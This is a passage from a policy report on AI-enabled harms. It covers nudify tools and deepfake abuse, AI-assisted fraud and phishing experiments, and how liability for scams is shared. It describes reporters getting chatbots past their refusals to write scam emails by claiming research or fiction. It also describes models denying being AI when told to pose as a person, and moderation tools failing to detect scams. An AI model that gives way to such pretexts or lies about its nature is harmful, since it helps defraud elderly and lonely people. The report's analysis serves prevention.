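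The criminal part of the Act has at least made some users more careful. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied posts on 4chan and Reddit from June to November 2025. One 4chan user asked whether the new law had led to any arrests, and another answered that it had not. Others shared material in groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, because they thought the law did not cover it. This displacement may still reduce the harm if a picture reaches fewer people, but it also makes the abuser harder to find.

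### Eleven technologies and their bottlenecks

The Act covers only one part of a long supply chain. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) drew on more than a hundred sources to identify 11 kinds of technology that support sexual deepfakes.

| Role | Technologies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; AI models; interfaces | Collections of nude images; Stable Diffusion; nudify websites |
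| Distribution | Distribution channels | Social networks, deepfake sites |
| Discovery | Communities of deepfake makers; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores | Telegram groups, Google, Instagram adverts |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms; critical service providers | Sites that host models; web hosting and login services |
| Money | Payment processors | Cards, cryptocurrency |

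The map shows where someone could intervene, but an intervention works only at a bottleneck that much of the abuse passes through and can't easily avoid. The best recent data on nudify tools come from *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online harms. The institute found 181 websites that could turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual image. Together the sites had about 40 million visitors a month, though someone who visited several sites may be counted more than once.

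The ten most popular sites on the institute's list received 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026, or about 54 million a month. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025. These figures don't show a fivefold increase in traffic, because the institute also included face-swap and image-editing sites without proper safeguards, and some of their visitors had harmless purposes.

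**Search engines** brought in 25 percent of the visits to the top ten sites. Links on other sites brought in another 16 percent, including links in articles about the "best" undressing apps, which people often find by searching. Simple searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo led to nudify tools from the first page of results. All six chatbots in the institute's test refused to list such tools, which shows that a service can decline these queries. Promoters will try to get around any filter, though. Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, describes PDFs promoting nudify tools that someone had planted on university and government websites, which search engines tend to trust.

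Slightly more than half of the visits were direct, meaning that people typed the address, used a bookmark or followed a link that the tracking software could not trace. Removing the tools from search results would mainly stop new customers, because search engines can do little about people who already know where to go. Removal is still worthwhile if many of the new customers are teenagers acting on a whim.

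**Advertising.** Display adverts brought only 2.7 percent of visits, but that was still 4.4 million in three months. In the summer of 2026, Indicator reported that at least 11,336 adverts for nudify tools had run on Facebook and Instagram since February. Meta, which owns both, eventually removed 86 percent of them, but the adverts had reached millions of users. Patane found that newer adverts promise "spicy" videos instead of undressing, and that some of the websites behind them show automated checkers a harmless page. These tactics make adverts harder to detect, but Meta has less excuse for missing those that promoted websites or came from advertisers Indicator had already reported to it, which made up more than half of the total.

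Apple and Google have made more progress in their app stores. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. The companies deleted most of them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found nudify apps in both stores in March, but the same searches produced none in June. General photo editors that can be misused in this way are harder to find with keywords. It is also unclear how many people who would have downloaded an app went to a website instead.

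Blocking payments could make nudify sites less profitable, but the institute found that operators had prepared for it. Some sites show a familiar card payment page, while an intermediary converts the money into cryptocurrency. Others accept Telegram Stars, the messaging app's internal currency, which customers can buy through Apple or Google. One large site recruits people to take payments through their personal accounts and promises them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Visa or PayPal may therefore not deal directly with the site. The companies that convert card payments into cryptocurrency look like better targets, as do Apple and Google for Telegram Stars.

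Payments to promoters may be another weak point. Many tools reward customers for referring others, and one company claims to have paid $2.6 million in commissions. Medeiros and colleagues found that two-thirds of the Reddit posts mentioning nudify tools contained referral links. In October 2025, the company behind the most-mentioned tool gave itself the right to cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of the tool then dropped sharply, although some users moved to other tools. This was one company's decision, with no comparison group, but the drop suggests that much of the promotion depends on the reward.

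About three-quarters of the 181 sites relied on Cloudflare or Vercel to deliver their pages. Nothing suggests that these companies knew what the sites were doing. A provider can seriously damage a site by withdrawing its service, as happened to MrDeepfakes, but a nudify site can switch providers quickly because it has no large archive to rebuild. One owner often has several sites. The institute examined 28 sites closely and found at least 12 groups of web addresses with signs of common ownership. Providers would probably achieve more by sharing information about the operators than by blocking one address at a time.

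### Models that nobody can recall

None of these measures stops someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which models had produced the material on 4chan. They attributed about 42 percent of the fully generated images to Stable Diffusion and its successor SDXL, and two-thirds of the videos to Wan. All three models are open-weight. Wan's developers said they had filtered inappropriate content out of its training data, but users can retrain it to make sexual videos.

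The small add-on files that teach a model to depict a particular person are also hard to withdraw. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned files depicting real people in the spring of 2025. According to Ding and colleagues, journalists at 404 Media later found that users had copied more than 5,000 of these files to another site, Hugging Face. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in 4chan posts about models and add-ons that July and August, possibly because of the ban. Of the sexual models that Cui and colleagues traced, 63 percent had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available elsewhere.

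Some tools can now work from a single photograph and no longer need an add-on, which has made it easier to target people who are not famous. In Cui and colleagues' data, 56 percent of the deepfakes showed people who were not celebrities, compared with less than 5 percent in earlier studies. Part of the difference comes from where researchers looked, since MrDeepfakes allowed only deepfakes of celebrities.

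Open models make the problem impossible to eliminate, but home users may account for a small part of it. The 4chan collection averages almost 600 images and videos a day. If only 1 in 100 monthly visitors to the 181 websites made one deepfake each month, that would be about 13,000 a day. The 1 in 100 is a guess, and nobody can count what people make at home and keep private. Still, most people probably want a website that makes the deepfake for them, and somebody has to run that website.

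Even on 4chan, few people have the skill to make deepfakes. Most of those asking for pictures depend on a small group of makers, one of whom posted 780 items in the 41 days. Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 named users who began posting deepfakes after taking part in other ways, and 40 of them had previously interacted with users who taught the techniques. These findings suggest that police could have more effect by pursuing prolific makers and teachers than by picking users at random. They don't prove that the teaching turned users into makers, since people who want to learn look for teachers.

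### Bans on the tools

American state laws mostly punish individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 of them and found only five that explicitly regulate technology companies. Minnesota went further in May 2026 by forbidding owners of websites and apps to let people use them to nudify images. The law requires whoever runs the tool to make a model-level fix.

The main difficulty is defining a nudify tool. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make such material, so an operator might avoid it by calling the product a clothes changer. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue a company if someone has used its image generator to make a sexual deepfake and the company lacked reasonable safeguards. This test seems better because it covers general image editors without banning them, and a court can compare their safeguards with competitors' safeguards. xAI sued to block Minnesota's law in July. The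 technology writer Masnick, who wants society to shun nudify apps, agreed that the Minnesota law was far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

Since February 2026, it has been a crime in Britain to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone to create one. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, also makes it a crime to supply nudify tools and sets a 48-hour deadline for removing reported images. On 1 April, 163 of the 181 nudify websites were accessible from Britain. Repeating the count a year later would be a simple first test of the supply ban.

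The European Union's ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission, so it is too early to know its effect. Researchers could compare visits to the same nudification sites from inside and outside the EU, before and after that date. Some EU users will hide their location, which would make the ban look more effective than it is. A survey of teenagers inside and outside the EU would help check the result.

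Bans will be difficult to enforce against operators abroad. One of the most popular sites has company registrations in England and Belize, while its terms of service name Estonian law. The institute identified 14 companies behind the sites, and none was registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules. Bans may therefore have the most effect through the companies that operators rely on, such as search engines and web hosts. Companies that are reluctant to judge a site's morals can more easily refuse to serve it if its product is illegal.

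### Help for schools and victims

Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported that students used nudify tools on classmates, with at least 600 victims, according to figures cited by Medeiros and colleagues. The true number must be much higher if the survey finding that 1 in 17 American teenagers had been victims is even roughly right. Some schools in Australia and South Korea let students remove their photographs from the yearbook. This may reassure students, but it protects them very little because a classmate can take a new photograph with a phone. It also relies on potential victims to withdraw and requires nothing of the abusers.

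Lessons about consent and the law are more promising, especially where making a sexual deepfake is itself a crime, because they can reach a boy before he makes one. But we lack evidence that they reduce this abuse. A school district could test this by introducing the lessons in a randomly chosen half of its schools and surveying students in all of its schools a year later.

American victims can ask a platform to remove a picture and its copies, then complain to the FTC if it is still there after 48 hours, as Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) explains. That is a long time when a picture is circulating in a class group chat. Adults can also use StopNCII, a free service that computes a digital fingerprint of the picture on the victim's own device. It shares only the fingerprint with participating companies, which can then block matching uploads. But the victim needs a copy of the picture, and an abuser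 can make a new picture with a different fingerprint. There is no good evidence yet on how much these services reduce victims' distress or prevent further sharing.

### A combination that fits the abusers

The best-supported approach is to make sexual deepfakes hard to obtain for people who won't try very hard. This requires safeguards in every popular image tool, with legal penalties for companies that leave them out. X's restrictions on Grok are still the clearest example of safeguards being followed by a large fall in public abuse. Search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and payment intermediaries also need to act against nudify tools at about the same time, because customers can use another route if only one of them acts. Nobody has tested such a coordinated effort, so the case for it rests on how customers reach these tools and on partial successes such as action by app stores.

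Criminal law is the main option left against people who run open models at home, because developers can't stop them from using models already released, and closing one forum seems to achieve little. It makes sense to prosecute prolific makers of deepfakes first. So far, users seem to expect that nobody will be arrested, and a few well-publicised convictions might change that.

Victims should get support and quick removal of the images, even if neither reduces the total number of deepfakes. A girl who gets a deepfake of herself taken down before her whole school sees it has gained something important, although the boy who made it may still have the app.

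## Fraud: who can stop a scam most cheaply?

A scammer gains nothing until somebody pays, whereas a sexual deepfake does its damage as soon as other people see it. Nearly every scam therefore depends on a payment that a bank, an employer or the victim could stop, whether or not AI helped to set it up. The choice of where to act then depends largely on who can prevent the loss with the least money and trouble.

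### Fifteen payments after one video call

At the start of 2024, fraudsters stole about $25 million from Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm. Their target, an employee in Hong Kong, was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024). He then joined a video call with what seemed to be the company's chief financial officer and other staff, all of them deepfakes. Dezeen reports that the fake finance chief asked for 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and the employee felt reassured because the others on the call looked and sounded like colleagues he knew.

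Arup confirmed in a statement carried by MyJoyOnline that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, and said none of its internal systems had been compromised. It declined to confirm the size of the loss, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*.

| Point in the scam | Measure | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Making the fake voices and faces | The cloning tool demands proof that the person has agreed (a model-level fix) | Blocks that tool, but a gang hoping for millions can find another |
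| After the video call | The employee rings the finance chief on a number from the company directory | Exposes the scam before any money leaves |
| Approving the transfers | A second manager has to agree | Works unless the second manager trusts the same call |
| Sending the money | The bank delays large first payments to new accounts | Allows time for doubts, if the bank notices anything unusual |

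The call-back would very probably have worked, because the scam came to light when the employee raised the payments with headquarters, after the money had gone. The transfers averaged $1.7 million, so if they were of similar size, even a call after the first one would have saved about $24 million. The scam was harder for the bank to stop. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, points out that businesses regularly make large genuine payments, which makes a fraudulent one difficult to spot.

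A call-back rule is also cheap. Suppose a large firm pays 2,000 new accounts a year and each call takes $10 of staff time. The rule then costs $20,000 a year, so preventing one $25 million loss every 1,250 years would cover its cost. The deepfakes were probably decisive, since the employee had doubts until he saw them. But the cheapest remedy did not involve AI, as we would expect from Haddon's argument about causes and countermeasures.

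### How much fraud involves AI

One spectacular case is little evidence of how often this happens. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the best official attempt at a count. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center labelled 22,364 of the complaints it received in 2025 as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. PPC Land gives the totals for all complaints as 1,008,597 and $20.877 billion, so AI-labelled cases made up about 2 percent of complaints and 4 percent of losses.

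The share varies a good deal by type of fraud. In business email compromise, the category closest to the Arup case, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payments.

| Type of fraud, United States, 2025 | Losses labelled AI-related | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3 billion | 1% |
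| Romance and other abuse of trust | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 3% |

These shares could be too high or too low. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, which misses every victim who never realised that a chatbot had written the messages. But the label would also cover someone who lost money on a fictitious "AI trading robot", even if the criminals used no AI. That matters because investment fraud makes up 71 percent of the AI-related losses. The bureau takes the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. It may be right, but we would see the same gap if most investment scams still didn't use AI.

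Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not measure AI's marginal risk, because a gang that writes its messages with a chatbot might have stolen just as much money with messages written by hand.

The British figures don't record whether AI was used. According to UK Finance, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025. Authorised push payment fraud, in which victims are tricked into sending the money themselves, made up £576 million of this, 19 percent more than in 2024. But losses fell for the scams that a cloned face or voice should help most. Losses from "CEO fraud", in which the scammer poses as the victim's boss, fell by 53 percent to £5.6 million, in 197 cases. Losses to scammers posing as the police or the victim's bank fell by 18 percent to £55.5 million.

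These falls are evidence against a wave of successful deepfake impersonation in Britain. They don't prove that AI was harmless, because banks were improving their defences at the same time, and losses might have fallen further without AI. The CEO fraud figure is also so small that one British case the size of Arup's would have more than quadrupled it.

### Spear phishing for four cents

Experiments can isolate AI's contribution better than complaints can, though they usually measure something short of a loss, such as clicks. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that 30 to 44 percent of recipients clicked on a link in phishing emails written by GPT, compared with 69 to 79 percent for emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules.

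A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Their tool searched the web for information about each target, wrote a profile, and used it to compose and send a personalized email. They randomly assigned 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, to four groups. The volunteers expected targeted marketing emails, not phishing.

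| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with corrections by a person | 56% |

AI did as well as the experts, but it had the advantage of tailoring each message to its recipient. The experts wrote a single email for their whole group, about research jobs open to students of any subject. With only about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from roughly 35 to 73 percent.

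The difference in cost is more striking than the click rates. Researching one target and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, or roughly $3 of labour at the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used. The AI did it for about four cents. This suggests that AI adds most by making it worthwhile to send carefully researched emails to people on whom a criminal would not have spent half an hour.

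How profitable that is depends on how many clicks lead to a payment, which nobody knows. Heiding and colleagues used rates from legitimate online marketing, between 0.6 and 7.9 percent. A phisher would recover the cost of building the tool with about 2,900 targets at the highest rate and 54,000 at the lowest. Both numbers are small for a criminal who can buy a list of email addresses, but the calculation leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

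The same technology can help defend against scams. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious various emails were, it caught 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 genuine ones. Eighteen genuine emails are too few to show that such a filter is safe to use. No office would tolerate a filter that wrongly flagged 15 percent of genuine mail, but such a filter would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 18.

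Reuters (2025) tested whether refusals would hinder a scammer. Its reporters asked six popular chatbots for emails to defraud elderly people. The chatbots mostly refused blunt requests, but all of them could be persuaded to comply, for example when a reporter claimed to be researching phishing or writing a novel. GPT-5, then newly released, complied after a reporter wrote "Please help". A chatbot that refused in one session could also write the email in the next. Claude and Gemini did consistently refuse one request, for an email asking elderly people for their life savings, which ChatGPT and Meta AI eventually wrote.

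The reporters and Heiding then sent nine of the emails to 108 elderly volunteers, and about 11 percent, or roughly 12 people, clicked. The test included no human-written emails for comparison, and the reporters had picked the most convincing of several dozen, so it measures the danger of a good phishing email more than AI's contribution. The chatbots are also more than a year old. Google retrained Gemini after hearing of the results, but a model cannot tell a well-disguised phishing request from an honest one, so better training has limits.

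### A week of messages

In romance baiting, a scammer befriends a stranger online, builds trust over weeks of conversation and then recommends a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations. Most had worked in Southeast Asia, and most had been forced to do the work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff did nothing but find victims and chat with them. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money.

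Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they had used ChatGPT every day. The workers used it to translate messages and polish the tone, and they pasted in victims' conversations to get suggested replies. They had not automated the whole scam, mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for AI.

The researchers tested whether AI could take over the trust-building by having 22 volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI. The software delayed its replies, split up long messages and added small typing errors. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46 percent did so for the AI and 18 percent for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

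In a group this small, those percentages represent about ten people and four people. The partners recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, which may explain part of the gap. The human partners had only six hours of training, so they were probably less skilled than someone who runs scams all day under threat of violence. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. The experiment is good evidence that AI can keep up a false friendship for a week, but weak evidence that it would steal more than an experienced scammer.

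Model safeguards did badly in tests by Gressel and colleagues. They ran three moderation tools over 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, and none of the tools correctly identified any. One of them, Llama Guard 3, caught 98 percent of tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands, but romance baiting looks like friendly chat until somebody mentions money. When instructed to pose as a person, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also denied being AI every time the researchers asked.

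Developers could hinder fully automated scams by training their models to admit they are AI even when instructed not to. This would do less against the compounds as they operated at the time of the interviews, when a person read each message and could delete an admission before replying. Account reviews look more useful there, because the workers paste in conversations in which they steer dozens of lonely strangers towards the same investment.

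These measures are harder to judge because many of the people who run the scams are forced to do it. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Managers threaten workers who miss their quotas and keep them in debt with inflated charges, in one case for "breathing seaside air". Police who raid a compound should therefore treat most of the people they find there as victims. If AI becomes cheaper than forced labour, the gangs may traffic fewer people, but they will also be harder to raid because they will no longer need large buildings full of staff. If safeguards keep AI expensive or unreliable, the gangs have a reason to go on using captives. Neither possibility settles whether the safeguards are worthwhile.

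### The least-cost avoider

When several parties could each prevent a loss, economists and lawyers often ask which could do so most cheaply. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, developed this idea, now called the least-cost-avoider principle, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Under this principle, the law should make the party that could prevent the loss most cheaply pay for it, because that party will then take a precaution whenever it costs less than the damage. Scammers are to blame for fraud, but they are hard to find and rarely pay.

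Suppose one kind of scam costs a bank's customers $1,000 a day. The customers could prevent it by checking every payment, which would take $1,500 worth of their time. The bank could prevent it with a $100 software improvement. If the customers bear the loss, they will sensibly do nothing. If the bank bears the loss, it will spend the $100. In theory the customers could pay the bank to improve its software, but thousands of people can't easily negotiate such a deal.

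The cost of a precaution includes the trouble it causes honest people. An AI developer is therefore unlikely to be the least-cost avoider of ordinary phishing, because its model would have to refuse honest users too. In the Arup case, the least-cost avoider was probably the company itself.

The principle is harder to apply when the best result needs precautions from two parties. Suppose a $50 check by the bank would halve the $1,000 loss, and a social network could prevent 40 percent of the rest by spending $20 on verifying its advertisers. With both measures, the losses fall to $300 and the total cost is $370. If only the bank is liable, the network has no reason to spend its $20, and the total cost is $550. If each pays half of the remaining losses, both save money by taking their precautions. This is the economic case for sharing liability, and it depends on each party having a useful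 precaution to take.

### Three rules for sharing the loss

Britain, Singapore and Australia have answered the question of liability in different ways.

| | Britain: reimbursement rule | Singapore: Shared Responsibility Framework | Australia: Scams Prevention Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2024 | December 2024 | Act passed in February 2025; duties follow as the government designates industries |
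| Scams covered | Payments that victims were tricked into making, up to £85,000, between British accounts | Phishing that lets a scammer take money without the victim's approval | Scams in general |
| Who pays | The victim's bank and the receiving bank, half each | The bank if it failed in its duties; otherwise the telecoms company if it failed in its own; otherwise the victim | Companies that failed in their duties |
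| Online platforms | Pay nothing | Pay nothing | Social networks, search adverts and messaging services are among the first intended targets |

The British rule is the simplest for victims, who get their money back unless they were grossly careless or took part in the fraud. It also gives the receiving bank a reason to be careful about who it opens accounts for, since it now pays half. Under Singapore's rule, a company pays only if it failed in a required duty, such as sending an alert when money leaves an account, so a company that has met every duty has little reason to do more. Australia's approach covers more companies, but victims have to show that one of them failed in its duties, which can be slow and difficult.

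None of the three schemes would have compensated Arup. The British and Australian schemes are for individuals and small organisations, and Singapore's excludes payments the victim approved. That fits the principle, because a large company can introduce its own call-back rule. British victims of CEO fraud, mostly businesses, got back only 20 percent of their losses in 2025.

Reimbursement has helped the people it covers. According to UK Finance, banks repaid 88 percent of the losses covered by the rule in its first year. Computer Weekly gives the amount as £173 million, which implies that the rule covered roughly a third of all authorised fraud, though the periods don't match exactly. Across all authorised fraud, including payments abroad and larger business losses, victims recovered 61 percent of their losses in 2025, compared with 62 percent in 2023, when many banks followed a voluntary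 code. The overall improvement is therefore smaller than the 88 percent figure suggests.

There is no sign yet that the rule has reduced fraud. Authorised losses rose by £92 million in its first full calendar year. The consumer group Which? pointed to large increases in losses from transfers abroad and between accounts at the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover, and attributed them to sophisticated AI-driven scams. The figures don't show that AI was the cause, and scammers avoiding the rule would produce the same pattern. However, those two kinds of transfer account for only about £22 million of the increase. Most of it came through Britain's ordinary instant payment system, which the rule does cover.

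Over a longer period, UK Finance's figures suggest that fraud shifted from one kind of scam to another. Between 2021 and 2025, losses from scams that divert a payment meant for somebody else, such as a builder or a bank, fell by £145 million. Losses from scams in which victims pay the person they meant to pay, as in investment, romance and purchase scams, rose by £138 million, so total losses hardly changed.

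| Authorised fraud in Britain | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment diverted from the intended recipient | £284 million | £139 million |
| Payment to a dishonest recipient | £299 million | £437 million |

British banks now check whether the name a customer types matches the account, and they show warnings before a payment. Both measures can expose a diverted payment, but they help much less when the victim trusts the recipient, because the name matches and the victim ignores the warning. The figures can't prove that the same criminals changed their methods, and some investment scams reported in 2025 began years earlier. Still, payment checks seem to work well against diverted payments, though criminals have many other kinds of scam available.

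The results from the other two countries are even weaker evidence about their rules. Singapore's police reported that scam losses in the first half of 2025 were about an eighth lower than a year earlier, but that total includes many scams outside the framework. Australians reported losing about A$2 billion in 2024, a quarter less than in 2023, but the Australian law had not yet passed. Closer cooperation between banks, telecoms companies and the government may have been enough to reduce losses there, though reported losses can fall even when fraud does not.

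### The company that sells the advert

Bank liability does nothing to stop a scam before the victim believes it. According to UK Finance, 66 percent of authorised fraud cases in 2025 began online and 17 percent began through telephone calls or texts. The online cases tend to be small and made up 32 percent of the losses. UK Finance wants technology companies to share the cost, which would suit its members, but it has a point, because a platform can earn money from a fraudulent advert and pays nothing when somebody falls for it.

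In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In late 2024 the company had projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95 percent certain that they were committing fraud, and charged other suspicious advertisers higher prices to discourage them. Meta said the documents gave a selective picture, and that the 10 percent estimate was rough and too broad because it included many legitimate adverts. It also said that users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by more than half in 18 months.

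The 95 percent threshold is hard to defend even if the true income is much lower. It would be right only if mistakenly banning an honest advertiser did 19 times as much harm as letting a fraudulent one carry on. That might be a reasonable view for Meta, which loses revenue whether the advertiser it bans is honest or fraudulent, but not for the public, since an honest advertiser can appeal while a scam victim may lose a pension. Charging suspected fraudsters higher prices probably keeps some of them out, but it also means that Meta earns more from each scam advert that remains.

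Platforms also seem able to do more at a modest cost. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one large platform in a trial, detection of fraudulent adverts improved by 30 percent. This is a good argument for making platforms liable for part of the losses from adverts they were paid to show. The argument is weaker for private messages, which a platform can't check without reading them.

AI may well add to this kind of fraud. The FBI describes investment clubs that recruit victims with AI-generated videos of celebrities and company bosses. A rule that required image and video generators to block depictions of famous people endorsing investments would help a little, but verifying advertisers works against every scam advert, including those made without AI.

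### When a familiar voice proves nothing

The argument so far supports society-level measures, but many of them depend on somebody recognising a person. The Arup employee checked whether the request was genuine by looking at his colleagues' faces and listening to their voices, which was a sensible check before deepfakes.

Voice cloning extends the problem to families. In a "distress" scam, a parent or grandparent gets a call from what sounds like a relative who has been arrested or hurt and needs money at once. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. A frightened grandfather on a poor phone line would probably do no better. No company stands between him and the caller, and the bank may see only an ordinary withdrawal.

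Automated conversation weakens another informal check. People tend to think that a stranger who has written to them every day for a month, remembers their sister's name and asks about their knee must be genuine, because no swindler would put that much effort into one victim. AI lets a swindler keep up this kind of contact with very little effort.

Checking something other than the person's appearance or manner still works. Calling back on a known number proves that the other person can answer it, which a scammer can't do with a cloned voice alone. Families can agree on a password, and banks can ask for approval on a registered phone. These measures cost almost nothing, but people have to remember them under pressure, and scammers tell victims to stay on the line and keep the matter secret.

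Some banks also have reason to worry, because they identify callers by their voices. The British figures are reassuring so far. Telephone banking fraud fell by 53 percent in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance partly credits voice recognition software, and also notes that fewer people now bank by telephone. A bank would still be unwise to rely on voice alone, because fraud could rise quickly once criminals had a reliable way to fool the software.

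Voice cloning is also the kind of fraud where a model-level fix looks most plausible. A company that clones voices can ask the speaker to read out a randomly chosen sentence, then compare the recording with the voice to be cloned. A scammer who has only a clip from social media can't easily supply that sentence. The check takes most honest customers a minute, though it is a bigger obstacle for those with an unusual need, such as restoring the voice of someone who has died. It is therefore far more targeted than any filter for phishing emails could be. Yet when the American magazine *Consumer Reports* examined six voice-cloning products in 2025, four required users only to tick a box.

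Determined scammers could get around a consent check. They might use one tool to fake the spoken sentence that another requires, or run an open-weight voice model that has no such check. Professionals commit most fraud, and they are more likely to take that trouble than teenagers who want a picture of a classmate.

The losses that consent checks could prevent are also small on present evidence. Americans reported losing just over $5 million to AI-related distress scams in 2025. If consent checks prevented half of that, they would save $2.5 million, or about 0.01 percent of all the losses reported to the FBI. Even if the real losses from these scams were 100 times as high, the saving would be only about 1 percent of the reported total. A check that takes an honest user one minute can still be worth requiring, especially as it would also protect people from cloned voices in harassment and political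 fakes. But a government that wanted to reduce fraud as a whole would achieve much more by making platforms verify investment advertisers.

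## Do model fixes take resources from social measures?

A government could require consent checks for voice cloning and also make platforms verify their advertisers. The two rules don't conflict unless officials have time for only one. Critics of model-level fixes often suspect that officials do face this choice, and that every pound or hour spent on models leaves less for schools, banks and victims.

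The claim that model fixes take resources from social measures covers at least four resources: money, expert time, legislative attention and public concern. It holds for a resource only if that resource is scarce and some of what goes to model fixes would otherwise go to social measures. A developer's spending may not meet the second condition. If a developer dismissed the staff who train its chatbot to refuse fraudsters, it would probably spend the savings on a better chatbot rather than on a hospital's network security.

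Testing models can also be worth funding even if it takes some money from resilience. Suppose that a pound spent on resilience prevents three times as much harm as a pound spent on testing. Spending more on tests then does net damage only if over a third of the money would otherwise have gone to resilience. If a tenth would have, the tests prevent one unit of harm for every 0.3 units that the lost resilience spending would have prevented.

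### The appeal of a single place to act

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why politicians might restrict models even if resilience would work better. A restriction needs few decision makers. An American president can invoke the Defense Production Act, which grants powers over private industry, without waiting for Congress. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and allocate money, agencies to work together, and somebody to get warnings and advice to the organisations that need them. Kapoor and Narayanan think the federal government is bad at this after decades of adding procedures and opportunities to block decisions.

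They also call restrictions "morally satisfying", because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. A better mail filter punishes nobody.

Politicians felt the same temptation before AI. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information online. The federal government also limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Congress narrowed the bomb-making bill before passing it, and court rulings and executive action eventually ended the encryption restrictions.

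In 2024, *AI safety is not a model property* suggested that people believe models can be made safe partly because that would be "convenient for everyone". Companies could establish that a model was safe enough to release. Researchers could work on the problem with the technical methods they already have. Regulators and courts would know whom to hold responsible, because a developer would be liable only if its safety guarantee failed.

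These motives are plausible, but Kapoor and Narayanan present their account of the politics as a suspicion. Even if they are right, a reason to favour model fixes doesn't prove that social measures lost resources.

### Money

Britain publishes enough figures for a rough comparison. Its science and technology department, DSIT (2025), planned to give the AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years to maintain its current operations. In October 2026 the government promised the institute more, in a package that also funded defences. The amounts below come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

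| Recipient | New money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing models, research and technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing medical countermeasures |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to defend computer networks |
| Vulnerability centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |

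The last three are society-level measures and together get £295 million, almost two and a half times the institute's share. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the package came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. Worry about models therefore seems to have brought in money for defences as well, the opposite of what the diversion claim predicts.

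This is one announcement by one government, and the defences might have received even more if the institute had received nothing. HM Treasury also didn't say how long it would take to spend each sum. If the £120 million covers the same four years as the earlier plan, the institute's budget for those years rises by half.

The institute's work is also hard to classify. Testing a model doesn't change it, and both developers and network operators can use the results. The institute has awarded grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects that protect society's systems.

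Foundation spending is harder to divide between model fixes and society-level measures. In June 2026 the non-profit OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Zaremba lists four areas of work in *Resilience in the age of AI*: biological threats, computer security, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. The fourth is largely about making models behave as intended, so not all of the money is for society-level measures, and the foundation has not published a split. Its larger promise of $25 billion also covers medical research.

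Zaremba also says that OpenAI's early team believed a good outcome depended primarily on solving the technical problem of alignment. The foundation still considers this critical but now describes it as only one part of what is needed. A funder's account of its own motives deserves some caution, but if the grants match this account, the foundation's interest in models has led it towards funding resilience.

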